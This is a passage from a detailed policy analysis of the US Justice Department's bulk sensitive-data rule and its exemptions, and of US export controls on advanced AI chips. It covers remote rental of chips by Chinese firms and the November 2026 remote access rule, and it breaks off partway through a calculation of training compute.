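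The ban and the security requirements apply once a company gives the same foreign party data on enough people within twelve months. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, gives the thresholds:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
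| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an IP address | 100,000 people |

If a data set mixes several types, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Removing names or encrypting the data does not take it out of the rule. The rule sets no minimum for location data from listed sensitive sites or for personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff.

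The rule prohibits selling or licensing data to covered persons. It also prohibits giving them bulk genetic data, or human samples that could yield it, under any kind of commercial agreement. Other vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", so a company may sign them if it follows security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The company must either keep covered persons away from the data or mask it so they can't use common technology to link it to anyone. It must also audit its compliance and keep records for ten years.

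Exempt transfers generally don't require audits, record-keeping or data masking. The department can still demand information about an exempt transfer, but it first has to suspect a reason to ask. A company that can describe its Chinese staff's access as exempt therefore saves considerable money and effort.

### The corporate-group exemption

The corporate-group exemption covers data transactions "to the extent" that they are both between an American company and its subsidiary or affiliate located in or controlled by a country of concern, and "ordinarily incident to and part of administrative or ancillary business operations".

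The words "to the extent" mean that an exemption can cover only part of a transfer that has several uses. If a file contains both payroll records and customers' medical histories, the payroll records can be exempt without the medical histories being exempt.

The rule does not define "affiliate." When a commenter asked for a definition, the department replied that the term was common in other national security programs. On an ordinary reading, it includes parents and sister companies, so an American firm with a Chinese parent could also use the exemption, even though the parent would be directing the business.

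The exemption shares the words "ordinarily incident" with OFAC's licenses and adds "part of", which requires a closer link to the activity. The word "necessary" does not appear. "Administrative or ancillary" excludes a company's main business, such as designing products. The rule lists ten examples of operations that qualify:

- human resources
- payroll, expenses and other corporate finance
- business taxes and fees
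- permits and licenses
- sharing data with auditors and law firms for regulatory compliance
- risk management
- business travel
- customer support
- employee benefits
- employees' internal and external communications

The list is not exhaustive. The department also gave examples of how it would apply the exemption, some in the regulation and others in its replies to comments:

| What the affiliate in a country of concern receives | Exempt? |
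|---|---|
| Bank details of American contractors, so that it can pay them | Yes |
| Fingerprints of American employees, so that they can enter its factory | Yes |
| Financial records for a fraud-monitoring system that the whole group uses | Yes |
| Financial records for developing a software tool | No |
| Access to the parent's databases, so that it can comply with an order under national security law | No |
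| Customer records, so that it can support all the group's customers, including those in the United States | No |

The fingerprint example shows how much the exemption allows by omitting the word "necessary". The factory already uses fingerprints to control entry, so collecting them from American visitors is an ordinary part of running it. The exemption lets the parent send them in bulk to a country whose government can demand them, even though the factory could probably use badges instead and a stolen fingerprint can't be replaced.

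The results also depend on whether the foreign office is a subsidiary or a branch. A branch counts as part of the American company, as it does under the Iran embargo, so sending data to a Beijing branch is not a transaction. The restrictions begin when the branch gives access to an employee who is a covered person.

### Customer support from a shared database

Suppose an American company sells home blood-pressure monitors to 200,000 Americans. Its subsidiary in Chengdu answers customers' questions by phone and email. The support agents log in to a single database that holds names, orders and the blood-pressure readings the monitors upload.

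1. The database is well over the threshold of 10,000 people for health data. "Access" includes the ability to read data, so it doesn't matter that an agent may open only thirty records a day.
2. The subsidiary is a covered person because it is a Chinese company.
3. It provides a service to its parent for payment, which makes this a vendor agreement. Unless an exemption applies, the agreement is restricted, and the company has to mask the readings or block access to them.
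4. Customer support is on the list of exempt operations. But when a commenter described an almost identical arrangement, the Department of Justice answered that it was not exempt, because the affiliate was also serving Americans in the United States on matters that had nothing to do with a country of concern.

This answer is clear, but it comes from the department's commentary, while the regulation just lists "customer support". One of the regulation's examples allows a subsidiary to see financial records when the parent's customers do business in the subsidiary's country or the subsidiary's customers do business in the United States. A company could easily read that as an illustration rather than a limit. A lawyer who checked only the Code of Federal Regulations might well tell the monitor company that its arrangement was fine.

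The case is harder if the Chengdu team helps only Americans who live in China or are traveling there. The support is then probably exempt, but access to the readings may not be. Seeing the readings is a normal part of the job if customers often call because a reading looks wrong, but not if most calls are about late deliveries. In either case, the login gives access to the records of all 200,000 customers, nearly all of whom are in the United States.

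The phrase "to the extent" suggests that this surplus access is not exempt, but the rule does not explain how to separate exempt from restricted access within one login. The department's other answers suggest that it would consider what the agents need. It refused to exempt a wealth-management firm's board member in a country of concern who could obtain clients' records, partly because a director doesn't need them. It also accepted the fraud-monitoring system on the understanding that staff would see only what was reasonably necessary. The safest choice for the company is a separate support database without the readings, but the exemption doesn't expressly require one.

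The rule also does not clearly settle what happens if the Chinese police later ask the subsidiary for its support records. The national security example is about a parent that opens its databases to satisfy such a demand. If the parent sent the records earlier for a permitted purpose, the American side of the transaction is already over. The parent has used the exemption as written, and only sending less data in the first place would prevent the exposure.

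### What companies asked for

The department received 75 comments on its proposed rule, and many commenters asked it to widen the corporate-group exemption. One wanted the exemption to cover "more corporate substantive operations-related activity". Others suggested exempting any transfer "necessary to a company's business", or all data that a subsidiary in a country of concern receives from its American parent. The last of these changes would have let a company give its Chinese subsidiary all its data. The department refused them all because they would not adequately reduce the threat.

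In more specific requests, companies asked about recruiting, billing systems, customer relationship management tools, financial planning and internal collaboration platforms, some of which they called "routine" and "low-risk". The department said the exemption probably already covered some of these, such as expense monitoring. For the others, it was unclear why a covered person had to do the work, or why a company needed the arrangement to operate in a country of concern.

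That is close to a necessity test, although the regulation does not contain one. A company considers whether its billing system is routine and has run for years without trouble, while the department asks why someone in China needs to open it. A system can be routine even if nobody in China needs access to it, so a company that relies on the word "ordinarily" may be surprised by the department's reading.

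One commenter asked to keep using a single shared system for analyzing business data because building a second would be burdensome. The department declined because such analysis looked like core business rather than administration. Cost will probably be the usual reason companies stretch this exemption. A company with one worldwide database has to pay to split it and gains only compliance.

The department also refused to exempt affiliates' routine research and development, and transfers to outside suppliers. It agreed to some requests, adding the example about customers who do business across the two countries and confirming that group-wide fraud monitoring qualified. In response to one commenter's concern, it also confirmed that exempt transfers do not have to be anonymized.

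A company that doesn't qualify for an exemption can apply for an individual license, but the Justice Department presumes it will deny the application and ordinarily grants a license only for a compelling reason, such as an emergency. The wording of the exemptions therefore matters more than it would under a program that readily grants licenses.

### Transfers within a group under Chinese and EU law

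The department defended its rule as much less burdensome than foreign ones. China restricts data exports to all countries, not just a few rivals. Its rules cover broad categories such as "important data", which the department called vague, and often require a government review before a transfer. China exempts some personal data from these reviews, but the transfer must be necessary, whereas the American exemption depends on whether it is ordinary. The Chinese exemptions include employee records that a group needs to manage staff across borders and details needed for a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking.

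EU data protection law has no general exemption for corporate groups. A French company that sends customer records to its own Chinese subsidiary needs a legal safeguard, such as standard contract terms or group-wide rules approved by a regulator. Ireland's TikTok decision applied this requirement to remote access by staff of the same group. Companies can transfer data for nearly any business purpose under the EU system, but the data must keep equivalent protection at the destination. The US corporate-group exemption limits the purposes of transfers but requires no protection at the destination.

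### Compliance transfers

A separate exemption covers transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes, and transfers that are an ordinary part of complying with federal law. For example, a bank may share customer data with a covered person while checking payments against OFAC's sanctions lists. The agreements listed in the rule include several with China, on customs, taxes and criminal investigations.

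One commenter worried that companies would rely on digital trade agreements, many of which contain general promises to let data flow across borders. The department shared this concern and stated that trade agreements do not qualify a transaction for the exemption. It also rejected a request to exempt anything that would "facilitate or otherwise relate to" compliance, because the commenter who made it had not identified any transaction that needed the broader wording.

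The compliance exemption covers American law, so a Chinese statute does not trigger it. Other exemptions, however, cover some of what Chinese law requires. The corporate-group exemption lists a subsidiary's taxes, permits and audits, and the financial services exemption goes further. In one of its examples, a regulator in a country of concern asks an American financial company's local branch for records of its business there. The company may hand over bulk data on Americans who live in the country or deal through the branch. At the industry's request, the Justice Department extended this example from banks to all financial service providers and added routine reporting.

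The same government may thus receive Americans' financial records through its banking regulator, but the corporate-group exemption does not let a parent company open its databases to satisfy an order from the intelligence services. The distinction makes sense for the company, which could not run a branch in Shanghai while refusing to answer its regulator there. It does much less to keep data from the intelligence services, because American officials cannot see what a Chinese regulator does with a file. The main protection is that the exemption covers only business connected with the country.

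The financial exemption also covers online shopping. A marketplace can send Chinese merchants its American customers' names, addresses and card details in bulk so they can fill orders. But an American bank that uses a Chinese data center to process domestic payments between Americans is not exempt, because those payments have no connection to China.

Some of the remaining exemptions apply where another part of the government can set the terms. Work under a federal grant or contract is exempt because the agency that pays for it can set its own conditions. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research may therefore hire a Chinese laboratory and give it bulk genomic data, if that is part of the funded work. An investment is exempt only if CFIUS has imposed its own terms and expressly designated that action as displacing the rule. An agreement like the TikTok draft would have needed this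 designation to be exempt. The telecommunications exemption covers voice and data services but not cloud computing.

### Drug approvals

A company that wants to sell a drug in China has to give Chinese regulators evidence that the drug works. The Department of Justice exempted such evidence from the rule, but on stricter terms than it set for corporate groups. The transfer must be necessary to obtain or keep approval, and the company must remove patients' names or replace them with codes. It may send only what a regulator would reasonably need to judge safety and effectiveness. Precise location data would usually fail that test even if Chinese law required it. The company must also keep records, because the data goes directly to a foreign government.

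The rule's examples show how the word "necessary" limits the exemption. Some countries require foreign drug companies to file through a local agent, and the exemption lets a company give the agent the data for that filing. It does not cover hiring a local firm to store and organize the same data beforehand, unless local law requires that too. The exemption also does not apply if the regulator requires patients' identities.

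One commenter proposed "reasonably necessary" instead. The department replied that it would be hard to separate the reasonably necessary from the merely convenient. It refused to extend the exemption to cosmetics and dietary supplements, since people need them less than medicines. But it accepted coded data, which researchers use to follow a patient over time, even though this data carries a higher risk of reidentification than fully anonymous data. It also widened the exemption to cover approvals in third countries, so a Chinese company, for example, could use American data to seek approval in Brazil.

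Drug regulators, including the FDA, sometimes visit a trial site and examine the full patient files. A commenter asked the department to exempt these inspections too. The department declined to allow bulk access to identifiable data, but said it would consider a general license. A company may therefore have to choose between refusing an inspector and breaking the rule, although the department doubted that such inspections happened often.

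### Clinical trials and the FDA

The exemption for clinical trials has looser wording. It covers whatever is "ordinarily incident to and part of" a trial that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, or one that supports an application to the FDA. The rule requires companies to remove or code names in data from monitoring drugs already on sale, but not in trial data. The department also chose not to require the records it requires for foreign drug approvals.

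The Justice Department had considered making the clinical-trial exemption temporary, to give companies time to move their work out of countries of concern. Companies objected that a time limit would hinder research, and the department set no end date. But it refused to exempt trials run only for a foreign regulator, because it was relying on the FDA's rules for clinical research to reduce the risk.

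On June 18, 2025, ten weeks after the rule took effect, the FDA announced a review of new trials that sent Americans' living cells to China and other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering. Doctors in the United States then infused the cells back into the patients. The agency claimed that some trials had not told participants about this and might have exposed their genetic data to foreign governments.

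According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA blocks new clinical trials that ship cells from US to China*, the FDA blamed the Justice Department's rule for making such misuse possible but gave no examples in its statement. The criticism was partly fair, because the department had exempted trials and required no reports from the companies that used the exemption. But before April 2025 no federal rule had generally barred companies from giving foreign laboratories this kind of data, so the exemption preserved an existing practice. The department had also relied on the FDA's own regulations to protect participants. If companies were sending cells abroad without telling the participants, those regulations or their enforcement had failed too.

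Removing the exemption might not have stopped the shipments either. The threshold for genomic data is 100 people, and many early trials of cell therapies are smaller than that. The department's definition of human samples also excludes any that the recipient intends to use only to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Cells that a laboratory engineers and sends back for treatment arguably fit this exclusion, unless the laboratory also keeps them or their genetic sequence for research. Some of these shipments may therefore have passed through a gap in the rule rather than through the exemption.

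The FDA acted under its own authority over trials, so it did not need the Justice Department to change anything. New trials would go ahead only if companies showed full transparency, ethical consent and domestic handling of sensitive biological material, according to RTTNews' *FDA Halts New Clinical Trials That Export Americans' Cells*. Domestic handling is the strictest of these conditions, because a company whose only laboratory is in China can't meet it by improving its consent forms.

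How far the FDA followed through is less certain. It announced a halt in its headline but a review in the text. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation* reported that it was unclear whether the review had begun or whether the agency would issue guidance. The clinical exemption and the other ten were still in the regulation when CustomsMobile last checked it in May 2026.

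### Enforcement so far

There is no documented abuse of the corporate-group exemption. No public enforcement action under the rule is known either, though one could have gone unnoticed.

Until July 8, 2025, the department did not prioritize civil cases against companies making a good-faith effort to comply. The audit and reporting duties began that October, and by August 2026 the law firm White & Case (2026) was telling clients that compliance was no longer a future problem. Cases of this kind are slow. Applied Materials paid its penalty almost four years after its last shipment to SMIC, and Berkshire Hathaway paid more than four years after Iscar Turkey's last shipment. A year or two without a public case is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying.

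Oversight is weaker still for exempt transfers, because the rule generally doesn't require companies to keep records of them. If the monitor company decided that its Chengdu team was exempt, it would not have to tell anyone, and the rule would not require its auditors to check. The department might learn of the arrangement from an employee, a breach or an unrelated investigation.

According to the Department of Justice, employees who report violations may receive an award if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. But the maximum civil penalty for a single violation is the greater of $368,136, adjusted yearly for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A transfer inside a corporate group may have no price, so the fixed sum could well be the maximum, in which case a tip about one such violation would not earn an award. Willful violations carry criminal fines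 of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The rule's knowledge standard gives companies some room for a defense. In judging what a company reasonably should have known, the department considers the company's sophistication and the scale and sensitivity of the data. A large company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know who could open its own database. It could more plausibly argue that it had honestly read "customer support" in its ordinary sense, and the department would have to rely on its commentary to respond.

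## Chinese companies' use of AI chips outside China, 2022 to October 2026

Under the Justice Department's data rule, a support agent in Chengdu who can read American records on a screen has access to them, wherever the server is. Until November 2026, BIS did not treat remote access to computing power the same way. An engineer in Shanghai could train an AI model on chips in Malaysia without BIS considering the company that supplied the computing power to have exported anything.

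BIS began controlling sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese group could still use such chips abroad by having a subsidiary in another country buy them or by renting time on chips that a foreign company owned. A sale to the subsidiary is an export because the subsidiary takes delivery of the chips, and such sales have needed a license since November 2023. Renting remained a gap in the controls because the renter doesn't take delivery of any chips.

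### Why BIS did not count renting as an export

In October 2008 an unnamed inquirer asked BIS whether the export rules applied to cloud computing. Customers would send in data and run programs on the provider's machines, and the provider would not see which programs they ran. BIS (2009) replied that the rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer.

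Other answers in the letter followed from this one. If a foreign customer took the results of its computing abroad, the provider was not the exporter, and it had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS still required an American provider to get a license if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries. But a provider that couldn't see the programs and didn't have to ask about the customer would rarely know.

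BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who used programs on a company's servers without downloading them. BIS found that this was not an export of software, so foreign government agencies could use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a license.

These answers were sensible for storage and office software, because most customers could probably have done the same work on computers they were free to buy. The AI chip controls of 2022 were different because their purpose was to deny China the computing itself. BIS feared that AI models trained on advanced chips would help design weapons. To train a model, a company needs many chips running together for weeks or months, but it doesn't need to own them, and it can then copy the finished model and take it home.

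Part of the 2009 letter applies poorly to AI training. BIS had barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even over a network. In the letter, it decided that this bar did not apply to a cloud service whose customers' work moved among many machines, because nobody could tell which ones a customer had used. A company training a large model usually reserves particular machines, so the provider can tell which ones it used. BIS also warned that different facts might lead to a different answer.

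The main argument, that the provider ships nothing, still applied to reserved machines, and the industry relied on it. The software trade association BSA (2023) cited both opinions in its comments to BIS on the chip controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a license.

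### The headquarters rule for subsidiaries

The October 2022 controls depended mostly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese group could generally have them delivered to a subsidiary in a country where no license was required. BIS ended this with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, and required a license for advanced chips going to any company, wherever located, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS would presume approval of applications for most other buyers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but not for these companies.

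The test is hard to apply to a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese group and a Malaysian one. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that exporters asked from the start whether a company could have several ultimate parents, and that BIS has not answered.

### The year of uncertainty

The requirement became unclear through a series of changes in which BIS never announced that it was dropping it:

1. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send the most sensitive AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS moved the headquarters requirement for those chips into the new worldwide one. The requirement for less sensitive chips stayed where it was.
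2. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it later.
3. Exporters then had to guess whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too, since it now stood in a section that BIS had said it would not enforce.

If it had lapsed, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the strongest. This was probably unintended.

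The announcement's legal standing was doubtful. On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that it counted as a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress and the head of GAO (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, so the decision mostly added to the confusion.

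On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the headquarters requirement still applied to all the advanced chips and that exporters should keep applying for licenses. It reasoned that its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only the rule's new requirements, and the headquarters requirement dated from 2023.

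That reading of the promise is reasonable, but part of the requirement was new. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew the chips were going to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In its new place, the requirement applies whether or not the exporter knows. BIS thus kept the requirement in the stricter form introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter who sold to a Chinese subsidiary in good faith during that year could have violated it.

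It is uncertain how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries that year. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) summarizes Reuters' reporting, in which one unnamed person in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. An anonymous paper then circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Neither source gave evidence that outsiders can check.

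Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. AMD, another AI chip maker, did not reply to Reuters. Nvidia's answer did not cover the server makers and resellers that buy and resell its chips. Any that had not received such a letter had only the regulation and the May 2025 announcement to go by.

The legality of any unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries in this period is open to dispute. BIS maintains that the license requirement never stopped applying, but a seller could argue that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it.

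### Chips already installed

US export rules also forbid people to use, store or service goods that they know someone exported illegally, so the guidance could have created legal trouble for data centers that had received chips without the required license. BIS therefore added that, until further notice, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise follow the export rules to "cease the ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the chips.

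This is an exemption for routine operations. It is looser than Huawei's temporary license because BIS set no cut-off date for the equipment and asked for no records. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS also did not define "bona fide operators." Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of business, and advises operators to recheck their obligations when they take on new clients or add capacity.

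There were good reasons for leniency, since a data center may serve many customers besides the Chinese ones and some operators had acted on a fair reading of an unclear rule. But a Chinese-owned operator that qualifies can keep training models on chips that BIS says needed a license. It would still need a license for additional chips, so the exemption should lose its value as the installed chips wear out or fall behind newer ones.

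Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, raised a separate problem that the guidance did not address. According to Tolomia, he argued that chip manufacturers such as TSMC no longer had to take extra care to check that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies.

### Rented chips in Australia, Malaysia and Indonesia

The documented rentals are much smaller than the number Reuters' source gave for subsidiaries. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* retells a Wall Street Journal report about Derek Aw, a former Bitcoin miner. Aw persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help buy servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. His company put more than 300 of them in an Australian data center, where they later ran AI models for a company in Beijing. Chinese firms had also rented Nvidia-powered servers from Google and Microsoft.

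In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 servers that their employer had rented, and planned to take the finished model home. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was "verifying the matter" (Fortune, 2025).

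Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the Australian and Malaysian rentals probably involved about 2,400 chips each. Although the customers were Chinese, the chips stayed where their owners had put them, so neither account describes an obvious breach of US export rules.

The best-documented rental involved INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips from one owner to the next in November 2025:

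1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley.
2. Aivres sold 32 server racks, holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million.
3. Indosat kept the racks and gave INF Tech the use of them.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia's sale took place inside the United States, BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Indonesia, and Indosat was not a Chinese company. The last step was a rental, which BIS had said since 2009 was not an export.

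Inspur, the Chinese server group that BIS had put on the Entity List, owned a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. That stake was too small to bring Aivres under the Affiliates Rule by itself, but it makes the deal look less innocent. So does the timing, since the Journal's sources said that Indosat bought the servers only after it had lined up INF Tech as a customer.

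The order of events might matter because BIS's guidance requires a license when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. Racks that Indosat bought with one Chinese customer in mind are arguably for that customer, even if Indosat owns them. But "for" is usually read to mean whoever receives the chips, and the lawyers who called the deal legal presumably read it that way. Morrison Foerster called BIS's November 2026 assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers "contestable". The INF Tech rental was therefore probably lawful when it began, though BIS may not agree.

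Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, including the other equipment in the racks. At that price, 200,000 chips for Chinese subsidiaries would have cost nearly $9 billion. Large technology companies could manage a trade of that size, but it should have shown up in someone's accounts, and Reuters' source provided no such evidence.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, advertises the use of Nvidia's chips on its website. This service would have been lawful even for Chinese customers. In a case involving the company, US authorities suspect that controlled chips were smuggled to China, but they have made no finding against it.

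Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to business filings summarized in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its cash-flow statement for 2024 shows only $844,555 spent on investments. If these figures are right, Megaspeed acquired nearly all its new assets without paying cash for them that year, perhaps on credit. The figures do not show who financed them.

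A supplier using the headquarters test would have found no warning in the ownership records. Swiftdata, a company registered in Singapore in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and both firms list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. But Singapore's government describes a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, as Megaspeed's former chief executive and chairwoman and one of its key controllers. The test can miss a person who directs a company without being named in its official records.

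US investigators moved faster on Megaspeed than in most of the older cases. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) takes its timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the site and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

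Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several inspections over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Nvidia as saying the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Nvidia was then investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). He resigned on November 12, 2026. On the same day, Megaspeed said it was examining its own chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Three days later, it again described its business as lawful.

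These denials are hard to assess without the inspection reports. Inspectors can count the servers in a data center, but they have to check that count against sales records. If a company bought servers through intermediaries, inspectors may not know how many to look for, which is probably why the Commerce Department asked Nvidia about indirect sales as well as direct ones.

Singapore's inquiry is based on fraud law, because the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

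### Whether BIS needed a new law

Members of Congress proposed to address renting by amending the statute behind the export controls. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler of New York, would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for access and punish violations.

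A House committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

Supporters disagreed slightly about what the existing law allowed. Lawler told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. He also praised President Biden for taking steps against it in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued under the existing statute. By his account, BIS already had at least some power to restrict remote access. But it never enforced the rule, so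 nobody had much reason to challenge it.

BIS had claimed a narrower power in May 2025. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in guidance that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. This resembles the weapons restriction in the 2009 letter and has the same weakness, because the provider may not know what the customer's model is for.

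The bill would make the most difference for chips that stay in the United States. When an exporter ships a chip to Malaysia, BIS can attach conditions to the shipment, including who may use the chip there. BIS has no shipment to control when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. The bill would cover both cases because its definition depends on where the user is. It also includes negligent access, so cloud providers that could ignore a customer's nationality before would probably have to ask about it.

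The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the campaign group FDD Action was still urging its passage in late June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS went ahead without the bill. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published that November, it placed the new control on chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies and called this a "logical extension of existing controls".

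## The US remote access rule of November 2026 and its exceptions

BIS could issue the rule without a new law because it controls the export of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Under a position BIS took in 2009, a cloud provider still exports nothing when a customer in Shanghai logs in. Since November 19, 2026, however, a company has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to certain data centers abroad. The requirement applies if the company knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Most such customers are probably Chinese. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

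### Who needs a license

The control is in section 744.24 of the export rules. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

An exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use when it makes the sale. The control also covers indirect access, so the exporter has to look beyond its direct customer. If a Malaysian data center rents to a reseller in Singapore whose own customers are in Beijing, a chip seller who knows this needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip sellers and data centers to check who owns or controls their customers. These checks go further than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A check on who controlled Megaspeed, for example, might well have identified Alice Huang.

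The control also applies to later changes of use. A data center might buy chips for Japanese customers and start renting them to a Chinese company two years later. Nobody ships anything at that point, but BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, so the owner or operator of the data center needs a license. The requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

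Huawei's suppliers had relied on a threshold that exempted foreign-made goods with few American parts. The remote access rule has no such exemption. An American chip remains controlled after a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, if the seller knows about the forbidden use.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no general presumption of denial. The number of licenses it grants will therefore partly determine how much computing power the rule keeps from Chinese companies. BIS approved about 70 percent of applications from Huawei's suppliers over five months when its stated policy was mostly to refuse.

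The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. A company in Beijing can still rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, because nobody exports the chips.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The control applies to a data center that gives these customers access to more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 20,000.

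A data center can rent out 600 chips rated at 20,000 each before it needs a license. That rating is realistic for a good chip. A January 2026 rule on licenses for sending chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China applied to chips rated below 21,000 (Federal Register, 2026).

The best-documented rentals would have exceeded the threshold. INF Tech had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Blackwell chips are newer and faster than the H200, and even at 20,000 TPP each they would have totaled 46 million, nearly four times the threshold. The H100s in Australia, probably about 2,400 of them, would have exceeded it at just over 5,000 TPP each.

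The new threshold is also tighter than the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers. That exception's limit was 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), more than twice the new threshold, and a buyer could have ordered the same amount again the following year. The new threshold limits the capacity a data center provides at one time, so the allowance does not grow from year to year.

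Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several sites, because BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five buildings with 600 chips each count as one data center only if they work this way. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, which is a lawful way to stay under the threshold.

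BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A data center could rent 600 chips to each of ten Chinese start-ups if each customer has its own allowance, but only 60 to each if they share one. Morrison Foerster's description points to a shared allowance, and the firm names the counting method as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

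### What 600 chips could train

The threshold can be turned into an amount of training without knowing which chips a data center uses:

1. Divide 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits. The result is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
2. Assume the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. That leaves 3 × 10¹⁷.
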